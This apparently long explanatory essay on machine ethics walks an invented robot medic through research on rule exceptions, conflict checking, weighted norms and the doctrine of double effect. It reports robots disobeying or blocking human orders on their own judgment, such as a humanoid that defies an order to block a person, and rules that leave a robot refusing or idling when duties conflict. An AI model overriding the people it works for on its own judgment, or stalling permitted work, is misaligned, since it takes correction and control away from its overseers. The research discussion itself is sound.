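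The fourth check causes more trouble because, in the 2015 demonstration, the robot has obligations only to its supervisors and administrators. A wounded captain could therefore order it to stop, but an unconscious captain or a private with the same wound could not. Choosing patients by rank would go against the Geneva Convention's urgency rule. The logic would allow a designer to give the robot a medical role with obligations to anyone who is wounded, but something other than speech would still have to start the checks.

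The robot could instead repeat the checks on its current order every second. The result depends on whether failing to help someone counts as harm. If it does, driving on may harm the Marine and stopping may harm the patients at the hospital. The rule then permits the robot to leave either task undone, so it adopts neither as a goal and does nothing, like Scheutz's robot with every action on its forbidden list. If failing to help doesn't count as harm, the robot has no reason to interrupt the delivery for the Marine.

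Mirsky and Stone's steps work somewhat better, because a standing goal such as keeping the wounded alive can conflict with the delivery at any point on the road. But the consistency check would also find a conflict with stopping, and the steps include no way to decide which conflict is worse.

In Slavkovik and colleagues' framework, a robot has a reason to consider refusing a new command if it would interrupt an ongoing task. This rule protects the delivery from interruption, but the medic needs a reason to interrupt it. The framework's override table doesn't help either. Suppose the medic stops for the Marine and the hospital orders it to continue. Leaving would endanger the Marine, so according to the table nobody can override the medic's refusal. But staying endangers the patients, who are also bystanders, and the table has no row for a refusal that endangers others.

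A newer model has the same limitation. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) have a human propose each action and a robot either obey or disobey. The robot scores +1 for blocking a harmful action and −1 for blocking a harmless one or carrying out a harmful one. They show that if the human can reach the goal safely, they will if both sides play optimally. Otherwise the pair are in a "safety trap", where the robot can block harmful commands forever and the human never reaches the goal. The basic game assumes that nothing changes while the robot disobeys. But a Marine who is bleeding to death gets worse in that time, and the robot has no move for treating the Marine.

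Briggs acknowledged this emphasis in Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No* (2016), saying that the research was generally about cases where a robot should "not act as opposed to act". Aha and Coman likewise class his and Scheutz's design as reactive, because the human starts the exchange by making a request. For the medic to stop, its designers have to specify a condition for it to check throughout the journey, whether or not anyone speaks to it, and what it should do when that condition is met.

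## How are exceptions written as rules, and why do the rules go wrong?

A SLEEC rule contains a condition that the robot medic must watch for, the action it must then take, and any exceptions in which it should do something else. Researchers at the University of York and their partners developed the notation with lawyers, ethicists and other non-engineers, so that people who know the norms can read the rules and argue about them.

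### From a principle to a rule

A principle such as respect for autonomy doesn't specify what a robot should do. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for turning such principles into rules and applies it to a robot that helps people dress at home.

1. The stakeholders choose the principles that matter for this robot, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.
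2. For each principle they find a proxy, which is something the robot can detect or do that stands in for the principle. Following spoken instructions is a proxy for autonomy, and the robot has voice recognition. This yields a preliminary rule: when the user asks for the curtains to be open, the robot opens them.
3. They look for other principles that the rule could harm. If the user is undressed, open curtains would violate the user's privacy.
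4. They decide which principle matters more in that case, and write an exception. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why.
5. They examine the longer rule for new problems. A refusal might upset the user badly, so they add that the robot opens the curtains after all if the user is highly distressed.

The stakeholders return to step 3 after each change and stop when another exception would no longer make them more confident in the rule.

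A proxy usually captures only part of its principle. A robot can check whether a user said yes, but not whether the choice was free and informed. For the medic, the principle might be the duty to care for the wounded, and the proxy might be whether the camera shows a person lying still. That proxy would miss a soldier who is sitting upright with internal bleeding, and it would include one who is only asleep. A robot's sensors also limit which proxies it can use, so a rule about distress is useless on a robot that can't detect distress.

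### How to read a SLEEC rule

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give the rules this form:

**when** trigger **then** response **within** time **unless** condition **then** other response

Triggers and responses are events, which happen at a particular moment, such as a smoke alarm going off or the robot making a call. Conditions are built from measures, which are facts the robot can look up when needed, such as whether the user is busy. The time limit and the exception clause are optional, and a rule may have several exception clauses. If an exception clause has no response of its own, the rule does not require the robot to do anything when the exception applies.

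When several exceptions apply at once, the outermost one, which is written last, takes precedence. The writer therefore ranks the exceptions by ordering them, intentionally or not.

When the robot checks an exception also matters. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a robot that must examine a patient within five minutes of meeting them, unless the patient is stressed. The exception applies only if the patient is stressed when they meet, so the rule still requires the examination if the patient becomes stressed a minute later.

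### A rule set for the robot medic

Here is an invented rule set for the medic. A response without a time limit is due at once, and "ReportCasualty" means radioing the casualty's position and driving on.

```
M1  when DeliveryOrdered then DeliverMedicine within 60 minutes

M2  when CasualtySeen then TreatCasualty
      unless cargoCritical then ReportCasualty
      unless casualtyCritical then TreatCasualty
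      unless underFire then ReportCasualty
```

Suppose the robot is carrying routine cargo and comes upon a Marine with a broken arm, and nobody is shooting. No exception applies, so the robot stops and treats the arm.

Suppose the Marine is bleeding to death, the cargo is still routine, and the road is under fire. The exceptions for a critical casualty and for gunfire both apply. The gunfire exception comes later, so it takes priority, and the robot reports the Marine's position and drives on.

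In the hardest case, the road is quiet but the Marine and the patients waiting for the medicine are both in mortal danger. The clauses for critical cargo and for a critical casualty both apply, and the robot treats the Marine because the casualty clause comes later. If the two clauses were swapped, the robot would drive on to the hospital. Neither order takes account of how many patients are waiting or how long they can last. The order of the clauses has replaced the comparison expressed earlier by +10 and −20, and a commander who approves the rules may not notice that the order matters.

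The robot also checks the rule's exceptions only when it sees the casualty. If shooting starts ten minutes after the robot has stopped, "underFire" becomes true, but nothing in M2 requires the robot to leave. The same is true if the hospital radios that the cargo has become critical. To cover these cases, the designers would have to write more rules, triggered by the start of gunfire and by the hospital's message.

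### The trouble with "unless"

English speakers don't all understand "unless" in the same way. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, start with the sentence "Ana is in Florence unless she is in Rome". It seems to imply that Ana isn't in Florence if she is in Rome, but listeners already know this because nobody can be in two cities at once. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she will miss the meeting if she is in Rome. The speaker could add without contradiction that she may still join remotely, so this inference isn't part of the sentence's meaning.

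Troquard and colleagues conclude, following the logician W. V. Quine, that "A unless B" means only "if not B, then A", which leaves open what happens when B is true. A robot ordered to "deliver the medicine unless you see a casualty" could see a casualty and treat them, deliver the medicine anyway, or park, without breaking the order. Adding "in which case" and another response specifies what the robot should do if it sees a casualty.

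Quine's reading also has an odd consequence, which is that "A unless B" is equivalent to "B unless A". "The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" would then mean the same as "the user is undressed unless the robot opens the curtains". Troquard and colleagues avoid such puzzles by translating the whole rule into if–then statements. When the user of the dressing robot asks for open curtains:

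- if the user is dressed, open them;
- if the user is undressed and not highly distressed, keep them closed and explain;
- if the user is undressed and highly distressed, open them.

Exactly one line applies to any request, and ordinary logic software can run the result. The translation gives the rule a definite meaning, but not the one Calinescu and colleagues describe. In Troquard and colleagues' version, a later exception counts only if all the earlier ones are also true. This changes the outcome in the medic example but not in the curtain example, where a distressed user who is dressed gets the curtains opened either way.

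| Situation | The last true exception decides | A later exception needs all the earlier ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken arm, routine cargo, quiet road | Treats the Marine | Treats the Marine |
| Critical wound, routine cargo, under fire | Reports and drives on | Treats the Marine |
| Critical wound, critical cargo, quiet road | Treats the Marine | Treats the Marine |
| The same, with the two "critical" clauses swapped | Reports and drives on | Reports and drives on |

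When the cargo is routine, the first exception in M2 is false. On Troquard and colleagues' reading, the robot then ignores the remaining exceptions, including the one for gunfire, and stops to treat the Marine while under fire. Two engineering teams that interpret the exceptions differently could load the same approved text into their robots and get opposite behaviour.

In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose replacing "unless" with IF, THEN and ELSE. They argue that a chain of "unless" clauses, read as "or", can translate into formulas that are not equivalent. With IF, THEN and ELSE, the robot reads from the top and acts on the first condition that holds. M2 becomes: if under fire, report; else if the casualty is critical, treat; else if the cargo is critical, report; else treat. This gives the same results as letting the last true exception decide, and a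 commander can see the priorities by reading down the page.

Changing the grammar doesn't make "highly distressed" or "critical" any less vague. Assadi and Inverardi handle vague terms with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Their robot grades the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, and combines the grades into a distress score between 0 and 1. In their example the score is 0.635, which is above their threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains. They treat being dressed similarly. For one user, a top might score 0.4, trousers 0.5 and socks 0.1, with 0.8 needed to count as dressed, so a top and trousers are enough but a top and socks are not.

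Letting users score their own clothes is a good way to handle personal and cultural differences. The distress score is harder to defend because a fever also raises temperature and heart rate, so the robot could open the curtains on a calm, undressed patient with flu. The threshold is also as sharp as any yes-or-no rule, since a rise from 0.59 to 0.61 is enough for a user to lose their privacy.

### Two faults in a care robot's rules

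The ALMI project built a prototype care robot, a mobile machine with an arm, for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps its user cook a simple pasta dish and can call for emergency support. Calinescu and colleagues use three of the robot's rules to show how sensible norms go wrong when combined.

| Rule | Trigger | Response | Exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | Mealtime arrives | Tell the user within 10 minutes | If the user is busy, remind them later |
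| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | The robot finds a person on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the person does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes |

The exception in R3 protects the user's autonomy. Someone who has slipped and feels fine may not want an ambulance, and the robot should respect that.

R2 and R3 can conflict when the user falls and refuses help, and then the smoke alarm sounds. R2 requires a call within two minutes of the alarm, but R3 temporarily forbids calling, so the user's refusal of help for the fall also blocks a call about a fire. Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as four minutes in their table of rules but three minutes in their explanation. The robot can't obey both rules if the call is due before the ban ends, which happens when the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall under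 a four-minute ban, or within one minute under a three-minute ban.

Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues found a similar conflict in the rules for a network of body sensors (*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, 2026). One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver if a patient stops the monitoring while at high risk. Another blocks the notification if the patient hasn't agreed to it and asks for privacy. In both systems, the consent rule and the emergency rule each look right when read alone, and different team members could reasonably have written them.

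Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening R3's ban to one minute, which leaves time to call about the smoke. But the robot would then be barred from calling for only one minute after a user refuses help, even when there is no fire. In some cases, it would still be unable to call about smoke in time. If the alarm sounds and the robot spends a minute on something else before the user falls and refuses help, the new ban covers the whole minute left for calling. The designers could avoid both problems by adding an exception for smoke to the ban. In Calinescu and colleagues' account of the working robot, a smoke alarm does take priority over a refusal, but the written rules don't include that priority.

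R3 has a worse fault, which arises even without a smoke alarm. If the robot finds the user unconscious on the floor, it doesn't call for help, because an unconscious person can't assent. The stakeholders used lack of assent as a proxy for a wish to be left alone, and the rule therefore treats a user who doesn't answer as if they had refused.

In the repaired rule, R3′, the ban applies only if the person does not assent *and* is responsive:

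- When the robot finds a person on the floor, it calls emergency support within 4 minutes.
- If the person is responsive and does not assent, it does not call for 1 minute.

The robot must now be able to tell whether a person is responsive, which the original design did not require. Calinescu and colleagues propose that it ask "Are you okay?" and use a deep-learning system to detect a reply. Changing a few words in the rule therefore added a new component that can make errors. If the user groans and the software counts this as a response, the ban applies. After the minute is over, the robot may call, but R3′ does not require it to, because the exception has replaced the original duty to call.

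### What the checking tools look for

Automated tools can find both of ALMI's faults before anyone builds the robot. The tools examine only the rules, so checking whether the finished robot obeys them requires separate tests.

One method translates the rules into descriptions of processes that advance with the ticks of a clock. A program called a model checker then explores the sequences of events these processes allow and compares the rules in pairs. This exposes the conflict between the rule about the smoke alarm and the rule about the refusal.

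The other method, from Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translates the whole rule set into logic. It treats the rules as a filter on possible histories, where a history is a timed list of everything that happens. A solver then searches for a history that passes the filter and has some further property. Depending on the property, the search can reveal four kinds of fault:

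- **Conflict.** The robot reaches a situation from which no permitted history continues. Whatever it does next, it breaks a rule.
- **Redundancy.** Removing a rule permits no new histories. If the robot must signal at once on a request to open the curtains, and open them within 20 minutes of signalling, a rule that it must open them within 30 minutes of the request adds nothing.
- **Over-restrictiveness.** No permitted history contains something the robot is supposed to achieve. In one example, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It is therefore gone after 25 minutes at most, although its designers wanted it to stay for 30.
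- **Insufficiency.** Some permitted history contains an outcome that the stakeholders want to prevent.

ALMI's rule for unconscious users was over-restrictive, because no permitted history included a call for someone who couldn't respond.

Feng and colleagues tried their checker on nine projects, including care robots, self-driving cars and drones that detect tree disease. Stakeholders including an ethicist, a lawyer and three engineers had written 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The checker took under a minute per project and still found 20 conflicts, 8 redundant rules, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 of insufficiency. (These total 68, although the paper's abstract counts 62.) Each conflict depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions that the robot could measure, which helps explain why the stakeholders had missed them.

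The stakeholders were co-authors of the paper, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who built the checker. Users without technical training may find such tools harder to use. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) offers explanations written by a language model because non-technical users struggled to interpret the model checker's raw output.

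Insufficiency was the most common fault and occurred in every project. The stakeholders sometimes had to debate whether an outcome was bad, for instance whether patients should be able to disconnect their health sensors. When they repaired their rule sets, 60 per cent of the changes added a rule and 10 per cent removed one, so a rule set tends to grow as people improve it.

A checker can only use what the rules and the stakeholders express. For example, it would miss an obvious conflict in M1 and M2. The robot has 60 minutes to deliver the medicine, and treating a casualty takes some of that time. But the language treats each event as instantaneous, so in the checker's analysis, treating the Marine takes no time. The designers would have to add a rule such as "when TreatCasualty then not DeliverMedicine within 30 minutes". The checker could then find that if the robot sees a casualty 40 minutes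 into the journey, it can't deliver the medicine before minute 70, which is ten minutes late.

The check for insufficiency has the same limit. M2 allows an enemy to stop the delivery with a fake casualty, but the checker will report this only if someone has listed it as a concern, and otherwise the rule set passes.

### Can the list of exceptions ever be complete?

Townsend and colleagues doubt that any team could think of every exception, however long it worked. They argue that a principle with all its exceptions built in would be too long for anyone to learn or use. They cite the philosopher John Horty, who points out that nobody has produced a satisfactory rule of this kind.

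Townsend and colleagues quote a similar remark by Alan Turing, who said in 1950 that nobody can write rules for what a person should do "in every conceivable set of circumstances". In his example, drivers stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but a faulty signal may show both. A driver may decide that stopping is safest, but this may cause a further difficulty later. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consult and follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe what a body or a machine will do. A robot whose rules of conduct do not cover a situation will still do something, even if nobody chose that action.

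The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart traced the difficulty to language and to the limits of foresight. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty the "open texture" of rules. Better drafting can reduce it but never remove it, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so haven't decided what they want in unforeseen cases.

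"Casualty" in M2 has this open texture. The word clearly covers a Marine with a broken femur, but it's doubtful whether it covers a soldier who is dazed by an explosion and has no visible wound. In military usage, it also includes the dead. The programmers can set a detection threshold that gives a definite answer in each of these cases. But if the commanders never considered a dazed soldier, the threshold can't reflect what they wanted for that case.

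John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, described a related difficulty known as the qualification problem. The list of conditions that an action depends on has no obvious end. A rowing boat can carry people across a river provided that it has oars, doesn't leak, isn't chained to the bank, and so on. M2 similarly assumes that the medic can treat a casualty, which requires that its arm works, that the injured leg isn't trapped under a vehicle and that the roadside isn't mined.

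McCarthy's remedy was to have the machine assume that nothing unusual stands in the way unless it has evidence otherwise. Briggs and Scheutz's small robot relied on this assumption at the edge of the table. The assumption spares designers from listing every obstacle in the rule, but the robot will still miss any obstacle its sensors can't detect.

Sean McKeever and Mike Ridge, whom Townsend and colleagues discuss, hold that a moral principle can be both finite and complete if it has a general clause covering every relevant consideration that could defeat it. A thoughtful person might be able to follow such a principle, but it doesn't help a robot that runs on SLEEC rules, because the robot can't measure whether "a weightier reason applies."

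### Leaving the rest to a fallback

A designer can answer that a robot doesn't need a complete list, because its rules only have to cover a limited task in a limited place and a fallback can handle everything else. The cabinets that carry linen along hospital corridors work roughly like this, since they can stop and leave anything unexpected to the staff. In the SLEEC language, the word "otherwise" introduces a fallback that the robot must carry out if it fails to make the required response in time.

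This is a good answer for the hospital cabinet, but it assumes that the robot detects when it has gone beyond its rules. ALMI would not have detected this when it found an unconscious user, because it had a rule for a person on the floor and the rule's exception was true, so nothing would have triggered a fallback. The same thing happens whenever a rule applies to a situation its writers didn't have in mind, and Hart's argument gives reason to expect such situations.

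The division of labour between the rules and the rest of the software can also leave people unprotected. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot that guides diabetic patients through exercises in a rehabilitation centre. When a patient stops exercising, it waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions, in this order:

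1. If the patient did too few repetitions, encourage them.
2. If the robot has already encouraged them, ask on its screen how they are and what they would prefer.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, suspend the session and alert a nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues use Troquard and colleagues' reading, so the robot considers the physical problem only if the patient has fallen short and has already received encouragement. Under this rule, the robot would show the next exercise to a patient who completes every repetition and then feels chest pain. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot wouldn't call a nurse every time somebody lost motivation. They leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary mission software, outside the SLEEC rules. That software must recognise the chest pain and override the rule, and checking the rule set alone can't show whether it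 will.

Even when the robot switches to its fallback, one fixed behaviour has to suit situations nobody imagined. The designers could add exceptions, for instance so that a cart carrying a wounded soldier doesn't stop under drone attack, but they couldn't complete that list of exceptions either.

An army could try to limit the robot medic's task until a simple fallback was safe, but the Marine would then hardly need the robot. The army might send it only along roads where a human medic could reach any casualty within minutes, and have it report and drive on whenever its rules didn't fit. The robot's ability to treat a wound matters most where no human can arrive in time, and driving on there may leave the Marine to die.

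## How can a robot weigh duties that no rule has ranked?

The order of two clauses in the robot medic's rules settled the conflict between the Marine and the hospital. A robot could instead compare its options when it reaches the Marine, most simply by counting the expected deaths under each.

### Counting expected deaths

These figures are invented for illustration. Three patients are waiting for the medicine, and a ten-minute delay raises each one's risk of dying by 2 percentage points. Ten minutes of first aid lowers the Marine's risk from 60 per cent to 20 per cent.

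- Stopping adds 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 expected deaths at the hospital.
- It prevents 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 expected deaths on the road.

The robot can't be certain how grave the wound is. Suppose it puts a probability *p* on the injury being as grave as it looks, and that stopping for a lesser injury saves nobody. Stopping then prevents 0.4*p* deaths, which exceeds 0.06 when *p* is above 0.15, so the robot should stop above that threshold. Each additional patient at the hospital raises the threshold by 0.05, so with 20 patients waiting the robot should never stop.

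The robot may also be able to report the casualty and drive on. If the report takes no time, the value of stopping depends on how much worse off the Marine would be waiting for someone else to help.

| Marine's risk of dying if the robot reports and drives on | Robot should stop if it is more than |
| --- | --- |
| 60% (nobody can come) | 15% sure |
| 40% | 30% sure |
| 30% | 60% sure |
| 25% | Never |

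A human medic who can arrive fairly soon therefore changes the answer more than adding a few patients does. Knowing who else is nearby may matter more than the robot's estimate of the wound.

### What the sum leaves out

Adding up harms requires a common scale, which can have odd consequences. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, point out that if an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which few people believe. The medic's sum avoids this problem only because every harm it counts is a death. The problem would arise if the delay put a patient's leg at risk instead of a life.

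The sum also leaves out promises. Suppose a surgeon has begun an operation because the robot's commander promised the medicine by noon. Better figures would include the fact that a delay endangers that patient more than the others. But many people think that breaking a promise needs more justification than a slightly better total.

The sum also ignores roles. It gives the same answer for the medic and for an ammunition truck with the same first-aid equipment, although only the medic has a standing duty to treat the wounded. It ignores rank as well, which is right for the casualties but more doubtful for the person who gave the order. A commander who knew there were wounded on the road and still ordered the robot not to stop has presumably already weighed the matter.

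Other people also rely on deliveries. If medics often arrive late, hospitals will hold larger stocks or send two robots for every order. A calculation for one journey leaves out this effect because each stop does so little damage.

A designer can add some of these considerations as penalties, but someone has to choose how large each penalty is. If the commander considers breaking the promise as bad as 0.1 expected deaths, the robot should stop only when 0.4*p* exceeds 0.16, so it must be more than 40 per cent sure.

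### Norms with weights

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) give every norm a weight. They express the norms in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Their example is a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person.

| Norm | What the formula requires | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
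| Cleaning | Always: the rooms are clean | 1 |
| Courtesy | The robot does not talk to a person until that person has stopped talking | 5 |
| Self-protection | Always: the robot is not damaged | 200 |
| Safety | Always: no human is injured | 40,000 |

The robot can't obey even the cleaning norm perfectly, since the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. In standard logics of obligation, two conflicting duties can imply that everything is obligatory. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this by letting the robot suspend any norm at any step, for a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Each step's penalties count 0.99 times as much as those of the step before. Using the probability of each event, the planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty.

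They tested it in four situations:

1. **Ordinary cleaning.** The robot cleans for as long as it can and then recharges. It accepts a short lapse in cleaning because a flat battery would end its cleaning for good.
2. **A puddle.** Vacuuming the water would damage the robot, at a cost of 200. The puddle evaporates in three steps, so waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97. The robot waits, and cleans the other room if the person makes a mess there.
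3. **Broken glass.** The person has a 12.5 per cent chance of walking into the room at each step. Leaving the glass for one step costs at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up and accepts the damage.
4. **Broken glass during a phone call.** The robot can now warn the person, who is probably still on the phone. Interrupting the call and then leaving the glass there for good costs about 104, against 200 for vacuuming. The robot interrupts.

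These are sensible choices, but the fourth depends on how much the robot discounts later steps, which hardly looks like a moral question. Only about 4 of the warning option's 104 penalty points come from interrupting the call. The other 100 come from leaving the room dirty forever, and that total is finite only because later steps count for less. If each step counted 0.995 times as much as the one before, the warning option would total about 204 penalty points, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

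The weights also determine which trades the robot will make between duties. A room that stays dirty for ever carries a penalty of 100 points, the same as a 1 in 400 chance of injuring someone, so the robot would accept a slightly smaller risk of injury to keep a room from staying dirty. Designers could forbid such trades by ranking safety strictly above cleaning, an option Kasenberg and Scheutz leave for future work. But the robot would then give up cleaning altogether to avoid even the tiniest risk to a person.

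### Where do the weights come from?

Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the weights themselves. They suggest that a robot could learn norms from spoken instructions or by watching people. That might work for cleaning, which people do every day, but a robot medic would find very few examples of people choosing between a casualty and a delivery.

Commanders could instead work backwards from decisions to weights. Few could say how many deaths a broken promise is worth, but a commander might be able to say how sure the robot should be before it stops. In the earlier example, an answer of 40 per cent implies a weight of 0.1 deaths. Engineers could then calculate what that weight implies in other situations and ask whether the commander agrees.

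The method has other limits. It requires the probability of everything that can happen, which is known in a simulation but would not be on a road. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of norms, because the planner evaluates every combination of keeping and suspending them. Four norms give 16 combinations at every step, while the rule sets that Feng and colleagues checked, with about 26 rules each, would give about 67 million.

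Suspending a norm is at least better for the medic than removing it. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) describes a way to decide which conflicting norms an agent should keep, modify or remove. A medic that removed its delivery norm to treat the Marine would have no reason to continue to the hospital afterwards. If it only suspended the norm, the duty to deliver would return once the Marine was stable.

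### A quick check and a slow proof

If a robot gives its duties weights, enough good can outweigh almost any wrong. Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer instead wanted robots to prove that an action is permissible before taking it. Its 2014 plan had two stages. A fast check would use a simple logic to screen every decision, and slower reasoning would use a richer logic to work through any problems the check flagged. This saves time because most decisions on a delivery, such as how to get round a pothole, raise no ethical question.

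The slow reasoning starts only when the quick check flags something. A check that compared each planned movement with a list of forbidden acts would not flag driving past the Marine, because no such list includes driving along a road. The quick check would also have to look for omissions, for instance by flagging any person in view who might be hurt.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, show what the slow stage might do. Their logic can represent what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. They used it to automate the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about acts that have both good and bad effects. It allows such an act if:

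1. the act is not forbidden in itself;
2. the good outweighs the harm by more than a set amount;
3. the agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones;
4. the harm is not a means to the good; and
5. the agent would prefer not to have to act at all.

Their program leaves out the fifth condition, which requires difficult reasoning about situations that don't exist.

They tested the program on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can push someone in front of the trolley, which stops it but kills that person. Each death counts as −1, and the good must outweigh the harm by more than 0.5, so both acts pass the second condition. The program allows the switch but rejects the push because pushing someone uses that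 person as a means of stopping the trolley.

The simulations took 0.6 to 1.1 seconds each, and checking the conditions took up to about a second more, for scenes described by fewer than 40 formulas. The robot medic beside the Marine had time for this, but the convoy truck, with only a couple of seconds, did not. In a logic this expressive, a proof search may also never finish, so a robot would need a time limit and a default action. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, sketch an algorithm to help automate such proofs.

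### May the robot cause pain?

The doctrine should fit the Marine's traction well, since the same act saves a life and causes pain.

The first condition is easy to meet, because medics are allowed to cause pain during treatment. A designer could still rule out the traction by making "never cause pain" an absolute prohibition.

The second condition depends on the threshold. Traction that lowers the Marine's risk of dying from 60 to 20 per cent gains an expected 0.4 of a life. Even ignoring the pain, that is less than the 0.5 required in the trolley tests, so a robot with the same setting would refuse to treat the leg. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose that threshold for cases in which every outcome was certain, and their formalization cannot handle uncertainty. A later paper, *Strength Factors* (2017), proposes an uncertainty system for logics of this kind.

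The robot meets the third condition if its goal is to stop the bleeding. But an inspector has to be able to see that goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two driverless cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine. An inspector can read the explicit goals of a planning program, but a system that turns camera images directly into movements may have none, and asking it about its intentions would mean trusting its answer.

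The formal version goes wrong at the fourth condition. Most people would call the pain a side effect, since traction would work just as well on an anaesthetised Marine. The program tests for this by removing all its information about the people and objects involved in the bad effect, then checking whether the good effect still follows. If it removes the person on the side track, the other two people still survive, so it classes that person's death as a side effect. If it removes the Marine who feels the pain, there is no longer a Marine to save, so it classes the pain as a means and forbids the traction.

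Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition becomes unintuitive when the harm and the good involve the same objects. This is normal in medicine, where the patient harmed by a treatment is usually the one it helps. They also sketch another definition, for robots that follow a plan made of steps, in which a harm is a means only if some step requires it before a later step produces the good. No step of the traction requires the Marine to be in pain, so this definition allows the robot to treat the leg, while the first forbids it.

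Neither version includes the Marine's consent, though consent is much of what justifies treatment in real medicine. The doctrine also only separates permissible acts from impermissible ones. If stopping and driving on are both permissible, the robot needs another way to choose, such as comparing expected deaths.

### The robot that saved neither

A robot also has to keep to its choice while the situation changes. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested a small wheeled robot that had to cross an arena without entering a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second robot stood in for a person who couldn't see the hole and was heading for it.

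Twice a second, the first robot simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead. It estimated the danger of each move to itself and to the "person", on a scale where 0 might mean safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into the hole. If every move left the person equally safe, the robot chose a safe move towards its own goal. Otherwise it chose the move least dangerous for the person, even at some risk to itself. In practice, it left its route and drove into the person's path, which triggered the other robot's collision avoidance and turned that robot away from the hole. The first robot diverted without a call for help or an order, which few other robots in this field can do.

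With one person to save, the robot succeeded every time. The experimenters then added a second person, at the same distance from the hole. In a blog post of the same name, Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs:

| Result | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Saved one | 16 |
| Saved both | 3 |
| Saved neither | 14 |

In the runs where the robot saved neither person, it had time to save at least one. It would start towards one, detect the danger to the other, turn, and arrive too late for both. Its controller chose again every half second with no memory of what it had been doing, so a small change in position could reverse the choice. The controller also simulated only single moves, so it never compared a plan such as "save this one, then try for the other" with turning back. Winfield had deliberately not programmed a rule for choosing between the two people, partly because he thought ethicists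 should choose the rule.

The robot medic could keep reversing its decision in the same way. If its threshold for stopping is 15 per cent confidence, and its estimate moves between 14 and 16 per cent as the camera angle changes, it could spend several minutes driving back and forth beside the Marine.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the experiment to humanoid robots and added a margin, so that the robot enforced a new choice only if it scored at least 0.2 more than the next best option. The new robot could also disobey orders. In one experiment, the "person" ordered it to go to one place and then walked towards danger in another. The robot left its route, blocked the person's path, and carried out the order once the person had stopped. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*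 (2018) explains that the humanoid sampled only a few points, while its wheeled predecessor evaluated every point on a grid.

The margin did not stop the humanoid from dithering. When it had two people to save, it changed direction partway through three of five trials, and Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, calls it "pathologically indecisive". In a video that Winfield presents in *Could we make a moral machine*, however, the indecisive humanoid saves both people.

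A larger margin would make the robot switch tasks less often, but a medic that had started work on the Marine might then ignore a message that a patient at the hospital was dying. It would be better to include the time lost by turning round in the value of each option, so that the robot changes course when the news is important enough to justify the delay. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner already does something like this, because it compares whole sequences of actions.

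A margin also doesn't help with an exact tie. In one of Asimov's novels, robots facing a tie choose at random and then stick to the choice. Kolker and colleagues exclude random choices from their planner, partly for simplicity and partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. But if two people have equal claims and equal chances of rescue, a coin toss treats them fairly, and saving either is better than losing both.

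Designers who avoid randomness may introduce a bias without meaning to. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the experiment on a five-by-five grid and proved that a person never fell into the hole if the robot had detected the danger and had a safe path to that person. But one of the two people never fell in, while the other sometimes did. This unintended bias arose because the robot always moved first to the same corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and from there the hole could block its way to the second person.

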